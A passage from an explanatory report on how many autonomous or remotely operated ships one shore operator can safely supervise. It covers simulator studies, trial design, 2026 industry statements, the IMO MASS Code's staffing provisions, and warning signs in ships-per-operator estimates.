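The analyst can use these times to work out how long the ship waited, how long the call took and how much of the deadline was left. The results should give the number of missed deadlines and the longest wait in each phase, along with the average workload. They should also show how close the ships came to other vessels, since an operator can answer promptly and still order the wrong turn.

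The operators in the trial should be different people from those whose times went into the prediction, as they were when Crandall and colleagues tested their robot model. Suppose 12 per cent of 400 coastal calls are late, which is too far from the predicted 7.7 per cent to be a likely result of chance. The model gives 12 per cent if operators need five of the eight minutes to understand the situation, but longer or more frequent calls could have the same effect. The company can use the logged times to find out which input was wrong and correct it. It should then calculate a new number and test it with new operators, because the corrected model has only been fitted to the first trial.

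The company should use the simulator for any runs with more ships than the predicted number. At sea, it should start with fewer ships than the model allows and add one at a time.

### What ship simulators have measured

Three simulator studies that compared one vessel with several give some idea of what such a test might find, although none followed this procedure.

The largest study was *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, in which people did worse with three vessels than with one, with less time to act, and without decision support. Its 32 participants, either navigators or video gamers, supervised simulated autonomous ferries. Each participant first dealt with an event that the automation detected and handed over, then with one that they had to detect themselves.

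Monitoring for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected participants' boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

The experiment varied five factors, including the participants' background. Each factor had two settings, making 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. The researchers could compare three vessels with one across the whole group, but they had very little data on any particular combination, such as three vessels and 20 seconds to act after 30 quiet minutes. The 2023 preprint of *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* did report that monitoring time influenced performance when combined with time pressure, and that gamers had an advantage in some conditions. The published version gives these effects much less weight, so a company should not rely on them. Both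 versions report that performance fell with three vessels. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data, which an analyst could use to examine the slowest reactions as well as the average ones.

Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, ran two simulator exercises, also with gamers and navigators. Workload was unsurprisingly higher with three ships than with one, but this does not show whether three ships are too many. A more useful finding for a company planning a trial is that the display's design affected how well navigators understood the situation. Operators may be able to manage a given number of ships with one display but not with another.

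For the Leiden University master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) had thirteen men with some navigation experience each monitor one, three or six cargo vessels in four half-hour sessions. The first session was uneventful. In the others, another vessel broke the collision regulations, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failed. The display had no audible alarms or pop-up warnings, because Arholm did not want participants to rely on them.

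| Vessels | Workload rating | Average reaction time | Average closest approach in the narrowest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 37 seconds | 0.11 nautical miles |
| 3 | 2.58 | 25 seconds | 0.03 nautical miles |
| 6 | 2.66 | 52 seconds | 0.02 nautical miles |

Participants with six vessels reported significantly more workload and less awareness of the situation than those with one. The differences in reaction time and closest approach were not statistically significant, but with only four or five people in each group, the study could have missed even a large effect. The distances are still alarming. In the narrowest incident, vessels passed an average of about 200 metres apart when participants monitored one vessel and 37 metres apart when they monitored six.

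Participants who reacted faster in that incident tended to pass at wider distances, but Arholm found no significant link between the distances and how aware participants felt. Asking operators after a trial whether they felt in control may therefore be a poor way to measure their actual control. In another incident, reaction times averaged 55 seconds with a standard deviation of 76, which means that a few people, the ones a company most needs to know about, took much longer than the rest.

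None of the three studies was designed to measure neglect time or test a fan-out prediction. In Arholm's sessions, for example, incidents were scripted, so the intervals between them don't show how often real ships would need an operator's attention. Reaction times from such experiments could help an analyst estimate how long a ship waits unnoticed, but participants who expect an incident within half an hour probably react faster than an operator several hours into a quiet watch. Comparing one vessel with three also doesn't show whether an operator could safely supervise two.

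### Has anyone shown that it works?

In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels. They were in a good position to know, since one of them, Ole Andreas Alsos, had also worked on the experiment with 32 participants. However, they made the remark while introducing a different piece of research and did not describe a systematic search. A company could also have convincing results that it has not published. Christensen and colleagues add that most centres still have one operator for each vessel, so there may be little experience to publish.

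Massterly's trial with three vessels per operator began two months later and could become such a demonstration. Bridge crews were still on board, which makes the trial safer but harder to interpret, because a crew may solve a problem before the operator notices it. The company would need to publish how often this happened, along with the number of late responses.

### What companies said in 2026

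Companies that supervise several vessels describe their arrangements in general terms. Haagensen (2026), an Ocean Infinity executive, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that "a small onshore team" can oversee multiple uncrewed vessels in its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East. That phrase could describe two people with ten vessels or six people with six. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, describes a shift from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several, and warns of cognitive overload, but does not say at how many vessels it begins.

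OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, opened a centre in Singapore in September. According to Marine Link's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), certified master mariners there continuously watch uncrewed vessels, and the centre has passed an inspection against a trade association's recommended practice. The announcement does not give the number of vessels per pilot.

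Cargo ships are at an earlier stage. Krogness reports that the electric ship *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board in July while it awaited final approval. In the fleet system Kongsberg Maritime is helping to develop, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship, and the screens switch to a full view when one has a problem. This should make monitoring easier, but it makes the test with a silent failure more important, because the normal view may leave out the first sign of trouble.

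These accounts include no data on call rates, waiting times or missed deadlines, so another company cannot use them to decide how many vessels to assign to each person. An outsider also cannot tell whether a centre runs smoothly because one person can manage several vessels or because it has plenty of staff.

### What the rules require

IMO (2026) announced the adoption of its code for autonomous ships on 21 May. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for at least the first two years, according to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) gives 2032 as the date for a binding framework.

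The chapters on approval, manning and watchkeeping in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) set no maximum number of ships per operator. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a classification society notice, describes the code as goal-based. Under a goal-based code, IMO sets out what a company should achieve, and the company shows how it will do so.

Some of the provisions still affect the number. Each ship should have its own document stating the minimum crew, on board or ashore. A centre with several ships should also have a joint watch plan, which every flag state involved has to approve. Staffing should be sufficient for emergencies and fallback states as well as normal operation. When an emergency alarm goes off, dedicated operators should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over, so someone else may have to look after any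 other ships those operators were supervising.

IMO does not specifically ask for a trial of the number of ships per operator, but its approval process could include one. The company must agree on evaluation criteria with the flag state, and these could include a limit on late calls. Remote operators should help validate the system in "real-case scenarios" before it receives its certificates. The flag state can issue provisional certificates that allow a ship and its centre to operate during testing for a set period and area.

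National guidance can be just as general. In Britain, *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* makes the owner of a remotely operated vessel responsible for providing "an adequate number" of competent people to operate it safely and respond to emergencies. A company can also get approval for a particular number, as Massterly's earlier approval for two vessels per operator shows. Classification societies have their own rules, so a company should ask its society whether these limit the number or require a trial.

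### Signs of a bad estimate

Anyone who has to judge a ships-per-operator figure can spot some faults without repeating the calculation.

A single number of ships for the whole voyage means little, because the workload depends on where the ships are. One person can easily supervise six reference ships at sea, but six are far too many near the coast.

A figure cannot be checked unless its threshold is stated, because changing the threshold alone reduced the reference ship's fan-out at sea from 90 to 1.

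Inputs measured in demonstrations usually make the job look easier than it is. In a two-hour demonstration with five reference ships at sea, there is about an even chance that no ship calls. If one does, the operator is fresh and expecting it, and the people who built the system may be in the room.

Sometimes the predicted number comes from a timetable. Zhang and colleagues describe the six-ship concept as about ten minutes of inspection per vessel every hour, which leaves no time for calls from the ships. Arholm cites another version, with five minutes of active monitoring for each ship and then 30 minutes of watching all six. This leaves enough time for the four minutes of calls that six reference ships at sea would make in an average hour. But Arholm points out that MUNIN's report does not explain how the project arrived at the number or the schedule, or how it tested them. Both versions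 show only that six inspections fit into an hour, not that an operator would notice a problem during one. Zhang and colleagues write that it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively with current displays.

The most serious omission is the rate of missed deadlines. A supplier may truthfully report that operators with five ships were busy only 22 per cent of the time. The buyer should ask how many calls came in, how many missed their deadlines, and how late the worst one was.
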